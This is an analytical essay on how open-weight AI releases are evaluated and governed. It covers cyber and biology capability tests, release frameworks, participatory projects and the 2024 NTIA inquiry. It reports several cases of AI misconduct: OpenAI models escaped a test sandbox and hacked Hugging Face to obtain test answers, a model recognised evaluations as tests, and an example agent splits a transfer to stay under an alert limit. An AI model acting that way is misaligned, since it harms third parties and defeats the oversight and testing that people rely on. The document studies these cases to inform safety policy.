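In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the architecture, computing time and safety tests in detail. It describes the training data much more generally, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, code and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content such as hazardous biology. OpenAI also published a usage policy, but the models' Apache 2.0 licence already grants rights that such a policy would restrict.

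The main safety question was what somebody could turn the model into after release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks. They wanted to know whether these versions would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They reported three main results:

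- In biology, the modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every in-house test but one, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.
- In cyber attacks it also scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided.
- The modified model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. On most of the tests, though, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

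OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. It compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified rival models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a DeepSeek model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI used their scores to confirm that gpt-oss would not advance the frontier much. If OpenAI had finished a little sooner, the same model would have looked like a larger step. This is an example of the "boiling frog" problem, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single big jump.

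Before the release, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, tested the modified model directly and placed it above an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but below o3. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's methods but ran no tests of its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a methods review because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have.

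According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

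METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted five of the seven on drawing out the model's full abilities, but only two of the six on additional tests. The review still improved the evidence. For example, OpenAI replaced a version of a laboratory-protocol test that had overestimated performance, then reran all the models.

METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model, but could not judge whether the result was safely below the danger threshold. METR's findings came early enough to change the tests, but OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model.

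### Government tests of published weights

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models after their weights became public, when it no longer needed the developers' permission. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated it that month and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

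Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a fuller example. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later. It found that:

- GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.
- Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.
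- It seemed harder to hijack or trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested.

The last finding is useful to a company that wants to build on GLM-5.2, because hidden instructions in a web page or email are a danger to the company itself. It is little help in judging the risk of misuse, since people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards.

The UK's AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in the same summer. The model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI also found that a full attempt at its simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many more attempts.

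CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model's weights became publicly available. The findings could still help buyers choose a model, help defenders prepare, and influence the developer's next release. Z.ai, the developer, withheld the weights of its next model over cyber risks, but there is no evidence that CAISI's assessment was the reason.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. It published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised.

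This gap let the two governments publish first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

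Testing early also limited the evaluation. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber skill on a single benchmark. They could have done more with the weights. But four days remained before the release, so Moonshot could still have postponed it if the results had been alarming. The institutes reported their measurements and made no recommendation.

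Moonshot AI's own documentation was much less informative about risk. The model card, *Kimi K3*, fully describes the architecture and reports scores on more than 40 benchmarks, but has no safety section. The closest it comes is a note on a coding test that includes security tasks, which reports how often competitors' models refused a task or handed it to a weaker model but gives no such figure for K3.

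The licence mainly protects Moonshot's revenue. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to K3 as a cloud service. The previous year's K2 licence required only that large commercial users display the model's name, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

After 27 July, outsiders no longer depended on Moonshot's service. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The governments' result sounds less worrying, since K3 never took full control of a target in their exploit-building test. Both findings can be right because the tests measured different skills. A model may struggle to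 build the hardest exploits and still be good at using partial access once it has it.

A little-known auditor, Anzen Research, examined K3's behaviour rather than its cyber skill and published all its logs, so readers don't have to rely on its reputation. Rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations of K3. Some refusals came from the company hosting the model, not from K3. K3 also identified the tests as tests almost every time, which makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The findings could affect how people set up K3, but not whether it was available.

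### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he was not fully independent of the company.

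Z.ai had reason to be careful, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real software flaws. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 and Kimi K3 32.2, while the two leading American models scored 76.5 and 78.0. Z.ai reports these figures in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and writes under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the skill developed faster than it had expected. However, Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, so the skill was not a complete surprise.

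Z.ai used the same base model for both versions, so the whole improvement came from later training. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for cyber attacks as a worst-case test, the model's scores barely moved, which OpenAI took as some reassurance. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit score through further training. The models and methods were different, but Z.ai's result is a good reason not to assume that a model can't be improved because one team failed to improve it. A well-funded group might have been able to make a similar improvement using the public weights of GLM-5.2.

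It is hard to tell what the two-week delay achieved. Z.ai did not disclose in the model card what its partners tested, what they found or whether they could have stopped the release. It did launch a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which helps defenders if the projects fix them. But the ledger came out with the announcement, so most of the work behind it must have preceded the delay.

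Two weeks is also short compared with the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI estimated between closed and open-weight models. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is too dangerous to publish, but many organisations would need longer to repair their systems. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports his warning but suggests that early tests of other open-weight models make it look exaggerated. OpenAI sells a competing product, but it also had experience of the danger, because its own models had broken into another company's systems the month before.

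The weights spread quickly after release. The download page has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Anything a partner found now would come too late for most of those copies.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework that sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. Tse and colleagues base the choice of zone on four dimensions of risk:

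| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and supervision | People can use it anywhere, and nobody can see all of the uses |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, faulty training and human error | Everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams gets the model at once |
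| Enabling capability | What the model can do without extra safeguards | Assessors have to consider what a well-funded team could get out of it with further training |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand the harm and recover | It may improve, because defenders get the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Suppose a model is good at writing exploits for flaws that software makers have already patched. Releasing it might be tolerable if most organisations install patches within days, but not if they take months. The same model could therefore belong in different zones at different times.

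The dimensions also affect one another. An ordinary user may lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and upload the result for everyone. A model therefore belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is acceptable for uncensored and maliciously trained versions as well as for the original. In the yellow zone, where the developer restricts or stages access, hosting platforms also have to take protective measures.

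Tse and colleagues call transparency "a governance mechanism in its own right" because outsiders can inspect public weights. They also keep restricted and staged access for the yellow zone. These positions are compatible because scrutiny is only useful if somebody can act on the results, and staged access lets outsiders examine the model while the developer can still change or withhold it.

The framework has gaps. It contains no formula or numbers for combining the four dimensions, and Tse and colleagues say the threshold is a matter of overall judgement, so two developers could place the same model in different zones. Resilience is judged at the time of release, but the weights stay public if it later declines. If a model is found after publication to belong in the red zone, the framework offers only responses by hosting platforms, defenders and others.

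Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, though they don't assign it to a zone, and their only source for what happened is a post by Z.ai on X. They also recommend that developers give auditors full access before release, provide detailed documentation, and disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning and what risk remains. The GLM-5.3 card explains how to adjust the amount of reasoning but doesn't cover monitoring or remaining risk. The framework came out three months after GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's next release will be a fairer test.

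The framework deliberately leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. The main such incident among the cases here involved closed models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Its staff found no sign that the agent had altered public models or datasets. They did not know which model the agent ran on.

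Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing their cyber skills and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

The test itself caused the harm, which complicates the case for testing models before release. Developers and outside auditors both need strong containment when they evaluate dangerous skills. The incident also shows the control that a closed developer keeps, since OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it.

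Outside examiners again needed the developer's consent. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. On 26 August the two organisations published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Together, the two documents disclosed far more than was published about most of the releases above.

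The response attracted even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that American models had attacked an American company, which then turned to a Chinese model for help.

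Supporters of open weights, including the companies behind that month's industry letter, could reasonably cite this case. It shows that filters on commercial models can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that the defender can use an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. A ban on Chinese models, which some US officials were reportedly considering, would have denied Hugging Face's staff the model they used.

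But one incident is weak evidence about defenders and attackers in general. GLM-5.2 helped because it processed attack code without refusing, and it would do the same for an attacker. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it had the hardware and expertise to run a very large model at short notice, while a hospital or a small business might have had neither. And as the main download site for open models, the company has an interest in what people conclude from the incident, though it says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

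Defenders need a capable model that will accept the work, and vetted access to a closed model could also provide one, so the case doesn't establish that they need published weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would still have had to send the attack data to another company. An organisation outside such a programme when an attack begins has to rely on models it can run itself.

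## Projects that share decisions among many parties

A few projects have shared more of their decisions with outsiders than OpenAI shared with METR over gpt-oss. People tend to call all such projects "participatory", although the outsiders' powers differ a great deal. There are at least four:

- Being consulted. Somebody asks for outsiders' views and can ignore them.
- Drafting a norm. Outsiders help to write a definition, a licence or guidelines, though someone else may decide whether to adopt the text.
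- Holding a vote or veto. Outsiders can change or block a decision.
- Checking compliance. Outsiders can find out whether people follow the rules.

Outsiders can have one of these powers without the others. OpenAI consulted METR but gave it no vote, and anyone who tests published weights can check a developer's claims without having had a say in the release. A vote on the wording of a licence also gives outsiders much less power than a vote on whether to publish a model.

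### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience is the best-known attempt to share decisions about a large model among the people building it. Hugging Face coordinated the project, which ran for about a year from May 2021 and used free time on a French public supercomputer. More than a thousand researchers registered, many of them volunteers, and divided the work among about thirty groups. They produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters.

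Participants chose the sources for roughly three-fifths of BLOOM's training text, and the rest came from a filtered crawl of the web. According to the project's own 2022 paper, the organisers began with eight widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. BLOOM eventually covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

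Under this rule, people who knew the language and were willing to do the work made the decision. Speakers of languages with fewer than three volunteers had no say, and neither did the people whose writing ended up in the web crawl.

Members of the project also drafted BLOOM's licence, one of the first Responsible AI Licenses. It lets anyone use the model free of charge, including commercially, but prohibits thirteen kinds of use, such as giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version must place the same restrictions on the people who receive it.

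Checking compliance was the weakest part. The project had no practical way to see how people used their copies, and use restrictions of this kind are often no longer visible once people adapt a model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) still lists how enforceable these licences are as an open problem.

BigScience published BLOOM in July 2022, and people can still download it. Models from large companies soon overtook it, and the collaboration did not train a successor of the same size. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, carried on BigScience's approach to licensing. The rules that BLOOM's community wrote into the licence to prevent harm were probably all that kept the model from meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

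Garrido-Merchán also credits BLOOM with unusually open accounting of its carbon emissions. Electricity for the final training run caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 50 tonnes including equipment manufacturing and overheads. An estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 is 552 tonnes. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of shared governance, because hardware, model design and data centre can change emissions a hundredfold or more. However, shared governance may have made it easier for researchers to measure BLOOM's full footprint.

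### Why published weights are not a commons

BLOOM's makers shared decisions as well as files. Garrido-Merchán explains why this matters using the work of Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel prize-winning political economist.

Economists once widely assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it. Each herder on a common pasture gains the full benefit of adding another animal but bears only part of the damage, so everyone adds too many. Ostrom pointed out that this describes open access, where nobody sets any rules. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for a long time, some of them for centuries, and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. A bare release of weights has few of them:

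| Ostrom's principle | What published weights provide on their own |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The files are well defined, but anyone can be a user |
| Rules that fit local conditions and tie benefits to contributions | People can use the model without contributing anything |
| Users can help change the rules | The developer sets the licence and decides on new versions |
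| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can see what people do with private copies |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Nobody can withdraw a copy, and lawsuits are slow and expensive |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Users can complain to the developer or the hosting site |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | There may be no group to recognise |
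| Larger systems organise in nested layers | Developers, hosts and adapters act separately |

Garrido-Merchán defends the comparison with a pasture by arguing that the work around a model can run short, even though copying the weights doesn't use them up. Somebody has to maintain documentation, clean data, replace outdated tests and defend the licence, and large companies can benefit from that work without paying for it.

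The taxonomy covers five resources that people could hold in common: data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as benchmarks. A project that shares only one still depends on whoever controls the others. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights but keeps the data and computing power needed to make the next version, users have the model but no influence over its future. BLOOM did better because it combined public computing power, open weights and documentation.

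Garrido-Merchán concludes that projects last longer when they share several resources. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The taxonomy uses a four-point scale to rate how well developed each of Ostrom's principles is for each of the five resources, and Garrido-Merchán presents the ratings as a qualitative judgement. The ratings don't measure how long projects survived or whether they reduced harm. The BLOOM collaboration combined several resources, yet it produced only one model of that size.

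Ostrom's principles are also hard to apply to misuse. An irrigation district can reduce the water supply of a farmer who breaks the rules, then cut it off if the farmer persists. A model's community can exclude someone from meetings or future versions, but it can't take back weights that person already has. The farmers who make the rules are also mostly the ones who suffer if the water runs out. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model may never have used it, so a community of users could govern itself well and still accept risks that fall on other people.

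### Drafting the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) shared the drafting of its definition of open source AI much more widely than the decision to adopt it. Early in 2024, four volunteer groups examined Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV, and voted on which parts of each system people would need in order to use, study, modify and share it. OSI used the votes to list the required components, then took comments on successive drafts through a public forum, online meetings and workshops in several countries. Its board approved the final text.

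Some of the same people were working on related definitions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) has sixteen contributors, including OSI's Stefano Maffulli, Meta's Yann LeCun, and staff from Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. This overlap probably helped the groups use compatible terms, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of broad support than agreement among independent groups would be.

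The dispute over training data also became a dispute about process. Critics objected that OSI was relying on vote counts from small groups of volunteers and going ahead while contributors still disagreed about data. Their complaint has some merit. Volunteers can judge whether a component is useful for modifying a model, but how much secrecy a definition of "open source" should allow is a question of values that counting their votes can't settle.

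People who wanted to make sharing training data mandatory took part in the discussion and drafting but had no veto. OSI could reply that no process would have produced unanimity on this question and that someone had to decide. The process would still have been clearer if OSI had said at the start which questions the volunteers' votes would settle and which the board would decide.

Compliance is voluntary. OSI can say that a model doesn't meet its definition, but it can't stop a company from using the label, and Meta kept calling its Llama models open source.

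### The Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics organised and paid for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. More than 45 people from companies, universities, civil society and government took part. Twelve of them had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. At the meeting, participants matched types of harm to technical measures and looked for missing tools.

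The named authors include staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They also include Audrey Tang, listed under Taiwan Digital Affairs, and industry critics from the AI Now Institute. Eight of the twenty worked for one of the two hosts.

The research agenda has five parts:

- where in a model's development the public and affected communities could have a say
- content filters that people can adapt to different uses, languages and media
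- a map of open safety tools and the gaps between them
- the risks of AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text
- harms that existing definitions of safety leave out

The map of tools is probably the most useful part for developers. It found no open benchmark for testing a model's safety with respect to child abuse material. Developers need permission to use the usual filters, which miss newly generated images because they compare images with a database of known ones. Other content filters mostly handled English text in chatbots. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project to build and maintain open safety tools.

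François and colleagues warn that harmless steps by an AI agent can add up to a harmful result. For example, a banking agent might split a $30,000 transfer that would trigger an alert into several payments of $9,999, each below the limit. They propose monitoring whole sequences of actions, perhaps with a second model.

They also recommend traceability, which means documenting every component throughout development, including the sources of data and human labour. This would help auditors of both open and closed models, and would supply much of the information that published weights don't include.

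François and colleagues conclude that openness can make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny and more varied oversight. But the convening focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and left skilled attackers, tampering with training data and hidden backdoors for separate discussion. The case for restricting weights rests largely on what skilled attackers could do, so the convening's findings do not rebut it.

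The participants drafted an agenda that informed parts of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, but they had no vote on what governments or developers did with it. François and colleagues say that the communities most affected by AI still have too few ways to take part, and that existing lists of harms probably overrepresent developers' views.

### Dividing the work after release

Once the weights are public, no single organisation can carry out every safeguard. In April 2024 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub to work out who could do what. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes four roles. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a good example of how the roles fit together:

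| Role | What it could do about such images | Where its influence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains and releases the model | Screen the training data, add filters and test the model before release | Other people can retrain the model or remove the filters |
| Model adapter, which modifies it | Add filters and test the modified version | It controls only its own version |
| Hosting service, which distributes models and may run them | Ban models designed to make these images | It cannot see copies that people run elsewhere |
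| Application developer, which builds a product | Detect the images and let users report them | It covers only its own product |

Social media companies can also limit the spread of the images. Several of these measures still work after release, even though the original developer can no longer withdraw the model.

The guide lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and names a main actor for each and sometimes a secondary one. For example, providers should test for misuse before release, with help from adapters and application developers. It also repeats a suggestion that evaluators hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because fewer safeguards are available later.

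Companies don't always fit one role. A hosting service that runs models for its users can monitor use much as an application developer can, but one that only offers downloads can't. Some companies do everything from supplying computing power to selling the finished product. Partnership on AI notes that this may make a company easier to hold responsible, but that it also lets outsiders see less and gives one organisation more control.

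When many actors are involved, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem. Suppose a model provider leaves image filtering to application developers, and someone who adapts the model uploads a version that people can run without an application. The filter is then missing, although nobody has broken a rule. Partnership on AI's guide recommends better communication and documentation among the actors. That would help honest developers, but the guide doesn't assign anyone to check whether the others have done their part.

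Some measures also depend on users leaving them in place. According to the workshop, developers could not reliably build a text watermark into a language model's weights. Software that runs the model can add a watermark as the model generates text, but anyone with their own copy of the model can run it without that software.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter in support of open weights. The alliance aims to develop open tools for securing software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists well over a hundred partners, nearly all of them companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Palantir and Hugging Face. The few exceptions include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI.

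Members contribute tools for different parts of an AI system. HPE supports a way to verify the identity of agents and services, Hugging Face has contributed a file format that prevents weights from carrying hidden programs, and Microsoft has a system in which several agents search for software flaws and debate whether each one is real. The alliance also wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on the most capable ones.

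Its most interesting proposal for shared oversight is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, and anyone has been able to comment since 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would work roughly like this:

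1. An organisation reports an incident in confidence.
2. SAFE promptly warns others who may be affected.
3. Reviewers examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the surrounding software and the people operating it.
4. If similar failures recur, SAFE publishes tests, detection rules or advice that others can use.

The Linux Foundation compares this to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and says the aim is learning, not blame or enforcement. But Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a framework that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records. The two accounts are compatible if companies join voluntarily and then accept these duties. The duties would have little effect unless someone could discover that a member had concealed an incident.

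On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which promised neutral governance. The move should reduce worries about Nvidia's control, but it doesn't make the alliance independent of industry, since the Linux Foundation is funded largely by technology companies.

People outside industry can comment on SAFE and join the Open Secure AI Alliance. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that SAFE's proposed members include independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards bodies. The draft also recommends independent governance, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. These are still proposals, and neither Nvidia's launch announcement nor the alliance's home page in early September, *AI security has to be built in the open*, sets out a board, voting rules or seats for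 outsiders. For now, outsiders are consulted and can help with drafting, but they are not guaranteed a say in decisions.

Some important developers are also missing. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave as the reason that open-weight models could be used as weapons. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the launch list either. SAFE might therefore not have received a report from OpenAI about July's intrusion at Hugging Face, and the alliance has no say over most of the strongest open-weight releases. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, called for a "more global and geographically-inclusive approach" (Lwin, 2026, *Nvidia Palantir Hugging Face join 30 others*).

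### Capture, delay and control over releases

Well-funded members can dominate a shared project even if its meetings are open. They can pay staff to attend every meeting and write the first draft, while a volunteer or a small charity has to choose what to read. Neutral hosting and public comments make this dominance easier to see, but a voting rule can limit it. Suppose a board has nine company seats and three for outsiders. If a decision needs seven votes, the companies can ignore the outsiders whenever seven of them agree. If it needs ten, the three outsiders can block it together. The outsiders would also need independent funding, or the companies could gain influence over their votes.

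A veto can slow a project down, which is a serious problem when open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. BigScience took about a year and the Open Source AI Definition about two. The Columbia Convening's report came out seven months after the meeting and needed an update because companies had released new agents by then. By contrast, companies wrote the SAFE draft, and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published it eight days after the launch.

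The best reply is to separate writing the rules from applying them. A broad group could take a year to decide what evidence a release requires, and a small panel could then apply those rules within days. A panel that already had rules, testers and access might be able to decide in the 11 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, or the two weeks before Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3, but not if it first had to agree on its rules.

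The hardest objection to answer is that these projects rarely have any power over a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the developer alone makes the decision, without shared standards to guide it. BigScience is a partial exception because the people who shared decisions also built the model. OSI, the Columbia Convening, Partnership on AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance can influence what developers disclose, what hosts allow and how defenders prepare. This influence is useful, especially for accidents and careless use, but none of these groups can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

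A developer could give an outside panel a veto by contract, or a government could require one. The veto would have to apply before the weights are published, and it would need to cover competing developers to prevent much harm.

There is very little evidence on whether shared decisions lead to better outcomes. The projects mostly report how many people took part and what they produced. None compares similar models released with and without outside votes, and nobody has shown how much misuse BLOOM's licence prevented. SAFE could provide better evidence if it goes ahead, because it could record how quickly it warned affected organisations and whether the same failures happened again. Similarly, a panel with a say over releases could publish which decisions it changed and why.

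## What official inquiries and standards bodies have concluded

A government could require a veto over releases, which voluntary projects lack. Several official bodies have studied open-weight models, and the most thorough inquiry, in the United States, advised against restricting them for now. The documents below are advice to governments, guidance for people who build and run AI systems, or summaries of research, and none of them binds a developer.

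### The NTIA inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and recommend policies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, did this work. It opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with a notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that gave people 30 days to respond. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

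The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models", which are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could do so with easy modifications. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

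This definition excluded the open image models that people were already using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, the harm with the clearest evidence. Those models were too small to meet it. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, came in sizes from 800 million to 8 billion parameters. NTIA discussed these images anyway and warned that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

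### What people told NTIA

People chose whether to respond, so the 332 comments are useful for their arguments but not as a measure of public opinion. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the online version of its chapter on policy options, quotes many of them:

- Databricks, which sells data and AI tools to businesses, thought the biggest risks were the ones a ban would create, including damage to science, competition and transparency.
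- EleutherAI, which publishes open models, argued that public weights let many more researchers work on safety than the few inside large companies.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that no study so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon.
- Anthony Barrett wanted developers to start with restricted access, and to publish weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerged over a sufficient period.
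- Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the US constitution's protection of free speech. Some courts have treated source code as a form of expression, and the same reasoning might protect the publication of weights. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general right of this kind.

OpenAI commented that it had stopped several hacking groups with links to foreign governments from using ChatGPT, partly because it controlled access to the model. NTIA also concluded from this case that such groups may use closed models even when open ones are available.

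The Johns Hopkins comment is probably the most important of these, because both sides can cite it. Nobody had shown that open models made biological weapons easier to build, but the studies that might have shown it had not been done.

### The three options

NTIA considered three policies and listed arguments for and against each:

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights, for example through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release | Malicious people find it harder to adapt a model. Rival countries cannot build on American models as easily. | Outsiders learn less about advanced models, and safety research slows. Investment and talent may move abroad. The risk remains if other countries publish similar models. |
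| Monitor the risks and prepare to respond | The government gains time to build expertise, and can aim its measures at particular risks. | Monitoring is expensive. Reporting duties burden small companies and could expose trade secrets. Done badly, it might reduce risk very little. |
| Accept openness, or promote it through subsidies and government purchasing | Developers face the least regulation. Small businesses and universities get more access. | The government understands the risks less well and has fewer ways to respond. Promotion could increase misuse. |

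The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models rather than restricting them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It also worried that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to find out whether restrictions are warranted.

In 2024, NTIA took a fairly mild view of the risks. It believed no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could find on the internet. Even with better instructions, people would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA thought the largest short-term effect on cyber attacks might be in phishing and other forms of deception. That cyber assessment is out of date, because people can now download models that build working exploits.

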